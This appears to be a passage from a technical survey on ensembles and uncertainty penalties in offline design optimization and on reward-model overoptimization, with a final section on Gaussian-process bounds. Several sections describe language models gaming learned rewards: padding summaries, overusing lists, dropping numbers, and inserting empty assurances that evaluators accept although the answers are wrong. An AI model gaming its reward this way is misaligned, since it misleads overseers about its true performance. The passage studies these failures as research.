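The best level of caution also depends on what the policy will have to do. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learners that train offline and then continue in the real environment. The policy with the lowest model uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same, but the policy with the highest predicted return did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality.

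The paper therefore treats predicted return and low uncertainty as separate objectives and trains a pool of policies that balance them differently. Training with several penalty multipliers might not find the same pool. Suppose three policies have scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for return and certainty. With any weights that sum to 1, either the first or third policy gets a weighted score of at least 5, while the second always gets 4. No multiplier would select the second policy, even though neither of the others beats it on both scores.

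Once the learner is in the real environment, a selection program chooses a policy from the pool for each state, observes the reward and updates its choices. This approach performed best on average on both familiar and new tasks. A purely offline learner gets no feedback and must set its level of caution before it acts.

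## How do ensembles hold up when designs or text are optimized against a learned score?

When a surrogate scores a finished design or text, there are no simulated steps and no value network, so the edge-of-reach problem can't arise. A high score for a bad result is therefore an error of the surrogate itself. For both designs and text, researchers have compared single surrogates with ensembles that combine their members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus an uncertainty penalty.

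### Designs

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) has eight offline design tasks, each with a fixed dataset of designs and their scores. The designs include DNA sequences that should bind to a protein, drug-like molecules, superconducting materials and the bodies of simulated robots. A method may not query the true score, even to tune its settings. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark records the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

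Three of the benchmark's baselines take 200 gradient steps from the 128 best designs in the dataset. One increases the score predicted by a single network, another the mean prediction of five networks, and the third the minimum of the five. The minimum of five independent Gaussian predictions with a common mean is on average 1.16 standard deviations below that mean, so using it is like subtracting a fixed multiple of the networks' disagreement. The benchmark has no ensemble baseline in which that multiple can be adjusted.

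*Conservative objective models* take a different approach. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a single network $f$ to give low scores to the designs that an optimizer would find. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs and climb the network's current score for 50 steps. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the resulting designs and $\mathcal D$ the dataset, training minimizes

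$$\frac12\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f(x)]\right).$$

The first term fits the data. The second lowers predictions on the climbed designs and raises them on recorded ones, so that the network does not underrate everything. A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose the network could take any value at each input, hold $\mu$ fixed, and write $p(x)$ for the density of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

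$$f(x)=y(x)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

The prediction is therefore below the measured score for designs that the optimizer visits more often than they appear in the data. Where there are no data, the loss does not stop the prediction from falling, and the result depends on how the network generalizes. In practice, the training procedure adjusts $\alpha$ to limit the difference between the average prediction on the optimizer's designs and the average prediction on designs in the data.

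The final search also takes 50 steps, because training made the network conservative only on designs reachable in that many steps. The paper proves that, under several assumptions, the learned score does not exceed the true score near the data.

The table shows normalized true scores from the benchmark, where higher is better.

| Task | Best design in the data | One network | Mean of five | Minimum of five | Conservative model |
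|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Molecule (ChEMBL) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Network architecture | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Ant robot body | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
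| Hopper controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

The conservative model beat both ensembles on five tasks and lost on three, but many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. It clearly won on the two robot bodies and clearly lost on the superconductors. The benchmark scores superconductors and molecules with a random forest, another learned model, so the "true" scores on those two tasks may be wrong for unusual designs. It scores the other six tasks with exact values or a simulation.

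Averaging helped most on tasks where single networks gave erratic results. On the molecule task, the standard deviation of the score between runs was 0.31 for the single network and 0.005 for the mean ensemble. Taking the minimum instead of the mean made little difference on any task.

The most instructive failure was on the Ant task, where the gradient searches started from the best recorded designs, including one that scored 0.57, but after 200 steps the best of the 128 results scored less than 0.5. The searches try to raise the lowest of the five networks' predictions, so if they worked as intended, all five networks must have rated the bad final designs fairly highly and thus shared an error. This is an inference, since the benchmark's results include only the true scores. Abrupt changes in the true score probably contributed. For example, slightly changing the angle of one leg can ruin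 a D'Kitty design, and five smooth networks trained on the same data could easily all miss such a drop.

On Ant, an evolutionary search that used a learned score but no gradients reached 1.21 on average, though with a standard deviation of 0.73, so the search method matters as well as the surrogate. The mean ensemble's results for Ant, D'Kitty and the superconductors are identical, including the standard deviations, to those of model inversion networks, an unrelated method, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error. The minimum ensemble's results don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

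These scores do not measure the coverage of the ensembles' error estimates on the proposed designs. The lowest of the five networks' predictions could serve as a lower bound. If the networks' errors were independent, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would be too high only once in 32 cases, so the true score would exceed the minimum 97% of the time. Testing this on optimized designs would require comparing the minimum with the true score for every proposal. The best score among 128 designs is a poor substitute, because a method could overrate 127 of them and still rank first on the strength of the other one. Conformal methods for design target coverage directly. The conservative model gives a deliberately low score without an error bar, so one could check only how often the true score exceeds it.

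### Five reward models and a simulated human

An optimizer can keep raising a reward model's score for text long after the text's real quality has started to fall, which researchers call *overoptimization*. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent this. They followed a setup by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaces the human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and its choices became the training data for much smaller reward models. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

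Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model on the same data. They differed only in the random start of the final layer and the order of the data. With $R_i(q,a)$ as member $i$'s score for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, the researchers compared the mean, the minimum and a penalized score,

$$\frac1k\sum_i R_i(q,a)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i(q,a)-\bar R(q,a)\right)^2,$$

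where $\bar R$ is the mean. The penalty is a multiple of the variance, not of the standard deviation.

The first optimizer was best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. To compare search strengths across methods, researchers use the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original language model. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 8.4 for 12,500 answers. Even at this strength, the gold score did not fall with the minimum or the penalized score. With the mean, it fell when the labels were noisy. All three ensembles ended about 30% above the average single reward model without noise and about 75% above it with noise.

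Percentage changes in reward are hard to interpret because training on comparisons leaves the zero point of the reward scale arbitrary. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the gold model scored the answer obtained with the ensemble higher than the one obtained with a single reward model 58% of the time, with hardly any difference between the three rules for combining scores. With 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the penalized score.

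The second optimizer was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained the language model for 3,000 steps. The minimum and the penalized score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward in proportion to the divergence and so keeps the language model close to its starting point. With an ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. A 10,000-step run with the small penalty also stayed stable.

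In this setup, disagreement among the members did indicate exploitation. When PPO maximized the ensemble's mean score, the variance among members grew over training, almost tripling without label noise and increasing about 2.5-fold with it. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Accuracy on ordinary data was less informative, since the reward model with the highest validation loss did not suffer from overoptimization.

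Ensemble members may not need to be separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with one model whose three output layers share the rest of the network, again using a larger reward model's scores as the gold standard. Ordinary PPO overoptimized the single reward model. Both ensembles did better, and their gold scores were similar.

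### Twenty-five reward models and human labels

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share many errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble: *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members come from the same pretrained model, and *pretrain ensembles*, whose members come from different ones.

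Two of the three tasks used human judgments as training data, one about summaries of Reddit posts and the other about the helpfulness of an assistant's answers. In the third, the reward model checked whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the articles.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but optimization revealed differences between them. One of the largest reward models picked the best of $n$ Reddit summaries, and the table shows how much higher its picks scored, on average, than a random summary.

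| Which model measures the gain | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretrained model | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretrained models | 0.84 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

With 64 candidates, models from different pretrainings rated the gain 0.53 lower than the model that picked the summary did. Models from the same pretraining as that model rated it only 0.25 lower, so they shared more than half of this overestimate. An error common to all 25 models would not show up in these differences. The 0.53 is about twice the difference for four candidates. The winner's curse with independent Gaussian errors predicts a factor of 2.3, so it describes the growth fairly well over this range.

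Pretrain ensembles helped more than fine-tune ensembles. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones from the original language model. With 64 candidates and the largest reward models, the selected summaries won 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. More cautious rules did not improve on the pretrain ensemble's mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%.

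Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 did. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties, where a smaller penalty means stronger optimization. The table shows the evaluator's scores for Reddit summaries.

| Reward models used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
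| Smallest size: single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Smallest size: fine-tune ensemble, mean | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Smallest size: pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Smallest size: pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| Largest size: single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Largest size: fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Largest size: pretrain ensemble, mean | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |
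| Largest size: pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

With the smallest reward models, the strongest optimization lowered the evaluator's score in every case, but by less with a pretrain ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly at moderate optimization strength but not at the highest. With the largest reward models, the evaluator's score did not fall.

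But the evaluator was trained on the same human judgments as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared outputs using PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those judgments. These comparisons also favored the ensembles over single reward models, but under reinforcement learning the win rates fell as the language model being trained moved further from its starting point. This decline revealed overoptimization that the first evaluator had missed.

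The texts showed five patterns that pretrain ensembles did not prevent. The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. Summaries trained for factual consistency became short and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of a factual error but makes the summary less useful. In each case, the ensemble and its individual members rewarded the same pattern.

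### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The results overlap more than the papers' conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization under PPO when they left out the KL penalty. The disagreement is about how much exploitable error remains after that. The main differences between the experiments are these:

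| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Gold reward model, with or without 25% flipped | Human judgments in two tasks, factual-consistency labels in the third |
| Ensemble members | Five fine-tunings of one pretrained model | Five fine-tunings or five pretrainings |
| Strongest best-of-$n$ search | 12,500 answers (KL 8.4) | 64 summaries (KL 3.2) or 32 answers (KL 2.5) |
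| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps, in one test 10,000 | 20,000 steps |
| Measure of true quality | The gold reward model | Larger reward model, PaLM 2 and inspection of the texts |

Coste and colleagues got the better result with the less diverse kind of ensemble and a far stronger best-of-$n$ search, so neither diversity nor search strength can explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is the source of the labels. The gold model both produces the training labels and defines the truth. If it scores long answers slightly higher, long answers are better in that experiment, and a reward model that learns this pattern makes no error. The remaining errors come from small networks, limited data and randomly flipped labels, and these may vary more between members. Human judgments also contain patterns that are only loosely related to quality. In the Reddit data, for example, people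 slightly preferred the longer of two summaries, and every member could learn this preference and extend it to lengths that no one had judged.

A cautious scoring rule can fail even when the ensemble members disagree, if they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters, although the extra text is worthless. Per 100 characters, the mean grows by 1 point, the minimum by 0.8 and the mean minus the standard deviation by 0.86, so the optimizer keeps adding text under all three rules. Disagreement also grows, but more slowly than the shared error. A variance penalty would eventually stop the optimizer because it grows with the square of the added length, but with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalized score peaks only after 5,000 extra characters.

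Differences in training may also have contributed. Coste and colleagues measured quality throughout PPO training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained nearly to convergence at each KL penalty and note that a run observed midway may not have fully exploited the reward model. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues also chose each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, which a real developer could not observe. Neither study changed only the source of the labels, so the label-based explanation remains an inference.

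### How well does disagreement track reward-model error?

Before either study, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured the relation between disagreement and error directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Using the Reddit summaries, they fine-tuned reward models from one pretrained language model, giving each a new final layer. They first tested *active learning*, in which an algorithm selects the comparisons that humans label. If disagreement marks gaps in what an ensemble has learned, labeling the comparisons with the most disagreement should help more than labeling random ones, but it was no better.

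This could have happened even with a good uncertainty estimate, for example if all comparisons were about equally informative. So they ran a second test with known answers. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data, sampled labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on part of these labels. They measured the error for each pair of summaries as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the oracle's.

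The rank correlation between error and disagreement among ensemble members was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Under the same Gaussian assumption as for the simulated robots, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that members disagree more on the worse of two predictions 62% of the time, compared with 81% for Lu and colleagues' best measure on datasets from other policies. Yet the ensembles' overall probabilities were well calibrated. Most of their uncertainty reflects disagreement among people, so the probabilities can be right on average even when the epistemic part is poor.

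Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found support for this using separately pretrained members, though they showed that separate pretraining is not enough. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from the slow rise in correlation that thousands of members might give adequate estimates.

These correlations come from fixed datasets of text that nobody had optimized against the ensemble, so they do not contradict the large rise in variance that Coste and colleagues saw under PPO. A measure can rank ordinary summaries poorly and still rise sharply when text becomes extreme in ways that only some members reward.

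### Panels of different judges

More recent experiments use judges from different developers, which should have less in common than copies of one model. Afrin and Shihab tested how much this helps in a short search. They used five judges to score answers to 320 grade-school math problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small language model. The problems have known solutions, so the answers could be checked without another judge. They evaluated all 31 possible panels of the five judges to separate the effect of panel size from that of individual judges.

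The panel of five overstated the quality of the selected answers by 0.107 less than the average single judge did, on the judges' common scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Averaging thus clearly reduced score inflation, but the share of selected answers that were correct rose by a modest 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

They also compared six ways of using the full panel on 120 test problems:

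| Rule | Problems with a correct selected answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which models hidden common causes of the scores | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of the judges' errors | 13 |

No rule was significantly better than the plain mean, but the test was too small to rule out useful differences between the rules. The candidates included a correct answer for 44 of the problems, and every rule failed to select one for most of these. Only 3% of the small language model's answers were correct, and the test covered one type of task with at most 32 candidates.

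In a separate audit of panels from several model families, four judges had an effective ensemble size of only about 1.5. The audit used another judge to measure quality, and noise in that judge looks like error shared by the four, so the true size may be larger. The choice of that judge matters a great deal, because two candidates that Afrin and Shihab considered had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics answers and −0.21 on answers to open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders, and no one could tell from their scores alone which was right.

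Long training is a harder test than choosing among 32 answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the same kind of mathematics problem without giving it correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when given a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" At first the language model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the result of training with known answers. But with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

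They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the language model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The language model found solution templates that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answers were wrong.

Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as for a single evaluator giving 0.31, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.75. One evaluator giving a very low probability could therefore have made a template score poorly. Rentschler and Roberts did not test an explicit penalty on disagreement, which could help only if some evaluators still gave the templates low probabilities. They report that most did not.

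Giving a single evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems worked better than adding evaluators. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is probably because empty assurances don't raise the score of a wrong solution when the evaluator has the correct answer, and the language model can't predict which solutions will be checked this way.

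## When does an uncertainty penalty stay sound as search gets stronger?

The experiments with designs and text judged uncertainty penalties by the quality of what the optimizer found. A designer who has only the surrogate also needs to know whether to believe the penalized score. Write $q(x)$ for the true value of input $x$, $\mu(x)$ for the surrogate's prediction, $u(x)$ for its reported uncertainty and $\beta$ for the penalty's multiplier. The penalized score is

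$$s(x)=\mu(x)-\beta u(x).$$

The penalty is *sound* if the true value at the chosen input $\hat x$ is at least this high with probability $1-\delta$ or more:

$$\mathbb P\left(q(\hat x)\ge s(\hat x)\right)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A sound penalty can still lead to a poor choice, but the choice will rarely be worse than its score.

An uncertainty penalty can give a valid lower bound with high probability at each input separately and still fail at the input the optimizer picks. Suppose 1,000 candidates have the same true value and the same reported uncertainty, their errors are independent, and each penalized score is a valid lower bound with probability 95%. About 50 of the bounds will fail, and those candidates will score above the common true value, so the optimizer will pick one of them. The chosen bound holds only if all 1,000 do, which has probability about $5\times10^{-23}$.

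*Simultaneous* coverage is sufficient:

$$\mathbb P\left(q(x)\ge s(x)\ \text{for all } x\in D\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ contains every input the optimizer could choose. As with MOPO's bound, which holds for every policy at once, the optimizer's choice is then covered however hard it searches. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that even the posterior variance of a Gaussian process describes one input at a time, so it does not provide simultaneous coverage by itself.

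Selection does not bias an exact Gaussian posterior with the right prior, so a constant penalty of 1.64 standard deviations stays sound at the 95% level as search gets stronger. Without the right prior, the multiplier has to account for the strength of the search.

### Searching for understated uncertainty

Let $e(x)=\mu(x)-q(x)$ be the prediction error. Then

$$s(x)=q(x)+\left[e(x)-\beta u(x)\right].$$

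The bound fails exactly when the bracketed term is positive, and it fails by the value of that term. An optimizer that maximizes $s$ therefore selects for both high true value and failures of the bound. Adding the penalty shifts this selection from large errors to errors that are large relative to the reported uncertainty.

For example, suppose two candidates both have a true value of 10. The surrogate predicts 14 for A with an uncertainty of 1, and 12 for B with an uncertainty of 0.1. Without a penalty, the optimizer picks A. With $\beta=3$, A scores 11 and B scores 11.7, so it picks B. The penalty halves the prediction error at the chosen input from 4 to 2, but that error is now 20 times the reported uncertainty instead of 4 times. A penalty can therefore improve the choice while making the reported uncertainty at the chosen input less trustworthy.

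An ensemble sometimes understates its uncertainty by chance. If five ensemble members have independent Gaussian errors and no shared error, the standard deviation of their predictions is less than a tenth of its true size at about one input in 5,000. A search over a million independent inputs would include around 200 such inputs.

A high correlation between uncertainty and error doesn't rule this out. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the two as typically highly correlated on unfamiliar inputs, but notes that inaccurate uncertainties often make penalized methods perform worse. Correlation describes the bulk of the inputs, while soundness depends on the largest ratio of error to reported uncertainty among the inputs the optimizer could select.

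### Gaussian errors of known size

Suppose that the error of each candidate is Gaussian with mean zero, and that $u(x)$ is exactly its standard deviation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the fact that such an error exceeds $\beta u(x)$ in size with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. With $K$ candidates, the probability that any bound fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $Ke^{-\beta^2/2}$. This step is called a union bound, and it does not require independent errors. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ gives

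$$\beta=\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\beta$ rises only from 4.5 for 1,000 candidates to 5.8 for a million, so a penalty that grows slowly with the number of candidates is enough.

The slow growth depends on the Gaussian's thin tails and on knowing the size of the errors. The table compares this case with two others at the same confidence.

| Candidates | Gaussian error of known size | Gaussian error, size estimated from five independent members | Only the variance is known |
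|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 16 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8 | 88 | 4,500 |

In the middle case, the error of the ensemble mean divided by its estimated standard error follows Student's $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its tail probability falls only as $1/\beta^4$, so $\beta$ grows roughly like $K^{1/4}$. In the last case, Chebyshev's inequality bounds each candidate's failure probability only by $1/\beta^2$, so $\beta$ has to grow like $\sqrt K$. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for measurement noise. The multiplier there grows with the square root of a logarithm if the noise has Gaussian-like tails, but with the square root of the number of grid points if only the noise variance is known.

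### A rare error that all members share

Now suppose that the ensemble members share a large error on one input in 10,000, with almost no disagreement, and that these bad inputs score above all the others. A random search of $K$ inputs includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-10^{-4})^K$. Assume also that the surrogate is perfect on all other inputs, that the true values of those inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and that the bad inputs have an average true value of zero.

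| Inputs searched | Probability of meeting a bad input | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

More search helps at first but then reverses those gains, and no practical penalty multiplier $\beta$ prevents this. If the prediction at a bad input is 10 too high and the disagreement is 0.01, soundness requires $\beta=1{,}000$. An ordinary candidate with a disagreement of 0.3 would then lose 300 points, although real differences between candidates are only a few points. The usual calibration check would not reveal the problem either. A test on 1,000 random inputs contains no bad ones 90% of the time, and a single failure in 1,000 is well within the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

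A similar rise and fall occurs with real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers per problem, used a reward model to pick one, and checked it against the known solution. They estimated uncertainty with a second network rather than an ensemble. They trained this network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They trained it only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, and then the accuracy with 512.

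| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard and a quarter on MATH-500. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether the penalized scores were valid lower bounds, but the remaining decline means that stronger search still led to worse choices.

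### Bounds that hold for every input at once

A Gaussian process can have simultaneous coverage over infinitely many inputs because its assumptions limit how much the true function can vary between measurements. Srinivas and colleagues first assume that the true function is a draw from a known Gaussian process. They then place a fine grid over a continuous input space, apply the union bound to the grid points, and use the function's smoothness to cover the gaps. The grid has to be finer or larger in higher dimensions, but the multiplier depends only on the logarithm of the grid's size. With Teutsch and colleagues' formula, a grid of spacing 0.1 over a ten-dimensional unit cube needs up to 1.8 trillion points and gives a multiplier of 8 for Gaussian-like noise. The multiplier rises to 28 in 100 dimensions.

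Designers are more often interested in one fixed function than in the average over many random ones. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, cover this case. The user chooses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel defines a class of functions and gives each a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If the truth belongs to the class and its norm is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs $x$ and all rounds $t$,

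$$|\mu_{t-1}(x)-q(x)|\le\left(B+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta)\right)}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Here $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation after $t-1$ measurements, $R$ is the scale of the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could give about the function.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this bound because the bound covers all inputs at once. Part of the error would remain even without noise, because the measurements do not determine the function. This part never exceeds $B\sigma(x)$ for any function in the class. The noise adds at most $Z\sigma(x)$, where $Z$ is a random number that is the same for all inputs, so one probability statement about $Z$ is enough for the whole input space. The bound also holds when earlier results determined where to measure.

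Such bounds used to be too loose in practice. With $B=R=1$, $\gamma=5$ and 100 rounds, Srinivas and colleagues' multiplier for a fixed function is about 810 at 95% confidence, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's is 5.2. Both papers use the upper side of the bound to choose inputs to measure, whereas a penalty uses the lower side.

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning machines, tries only settings whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues found that all known implementations replace the proven multiplier with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the constant 2, they generated 100 functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 datasets for each, using the correct kernel throughout. In 27% of the datasets, the true function left the two-standard-deviation band somewhere on a fine grid, though the rate varied greatly between functions. One likely reason for these failures is that the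 grid extended well beyond the data. Without data nearby, the band reaches only from −2 to 2, whereas a function of norm 10 can take values up to 10. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself on a test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting.

Using the proven multiplier restores the guarantee if $B$ is right. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable limit on the norm from what they usually know about a machine. They instead use a limit on how fast the outcome can change between nearby settings, which physics or a detailed simulation can sometimes supply. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data, because a limit set too high makes the search overly cautious and one set too low may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert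 spaces* (2025) warns that the norm of the fitted function is too low an estimate, and proves safety for a method that deliberately overestimates the norm.

### When the function class is wrong

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, allow the truth to lie outside the class, as long as some function in the class is within $\epsilon$ of it at every input. The standard bounds are then no longer valid. After $t$ measurements, the mismatch can shift the prediction at $x$ by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes. If $\beta_t$ is the ordinary multiplier, a valid lower bound is

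$$q(x)\ge\mu_t(x)-\left(\beta_t+\epsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\right)\sigma_t(x)-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the multiplier has grown by 1 after 100 measurements and by 10 after 10,000. It has to grow because more data make the model more certain but not more correct. The model's standard deviation depends only on where the measurements are, so it doesn't rise even when the outcomes contradict the model. At an input measured $t$ times, $\sigma_t$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/t}$, so the extra penalty is about $\epsilon$. Far from the data, $\sigma_t$ stays near its starting value, so the extra penalty keeps growing with the number of measurements.

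Finding $\epsilon$ is difficult because it must limit the error at every input, not only on average. In the dose example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, the fitted line had a typical error of 0.06. But no line through the origin comes within 0.5 of the truth at every dose, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5.

Bogunovic and Krause prove that an average loss of order $\epsilon$ per round is unavoidable in general. One of their algorithms nearly achieves the best possible rate without knowing $\epsilon$, but it relies on new measurements and its confidence bounds may be wrong while it runs, so an offline designer can't use it.

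Some mistakes in the kernel leave the uncertainty bound valid. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that this is true for the squared exponential kernel when the assumed length scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar, is shorter than the true one. For other mistakes of limited size, the paper widens the intervals to restore coverage.

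### Why ensembles inherit none of this

In a Gaussian process, $\sigma(x)$ limits the error that any function of norm 1 can cause at $x$. Disagreement between neural networks does not limit error in this way, because ordinary training does not specify a class of functions or a norm, and an error shared by all members can be any size without changing their predictions. Ensembles are simple and usually well calibrated on typical data, but this does not give them simultaneous coverage. Osband's ensembles of linear models are closer to the theory because each member is an exact posterior sample, but five samples still give a noisy estimate of the standard deviation.

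Taking the minimum over the members implies a penalty with a small multiplier that varies from input to input. For $M$ members, the minimum is between $1/\sqrt{M-1}$ and $\sqrt{M-1}$ standard deviations below the mean, so with five members $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 2. Matching a multiplier of 4.5 would take more than 20 members even in the best case, where one member's prediction is low and all the others agree.

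Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules for reward models from a single formula. If $r$ is the score of a randomly chosen member, the cautious score is

$$-\tau\log\mathbb E\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

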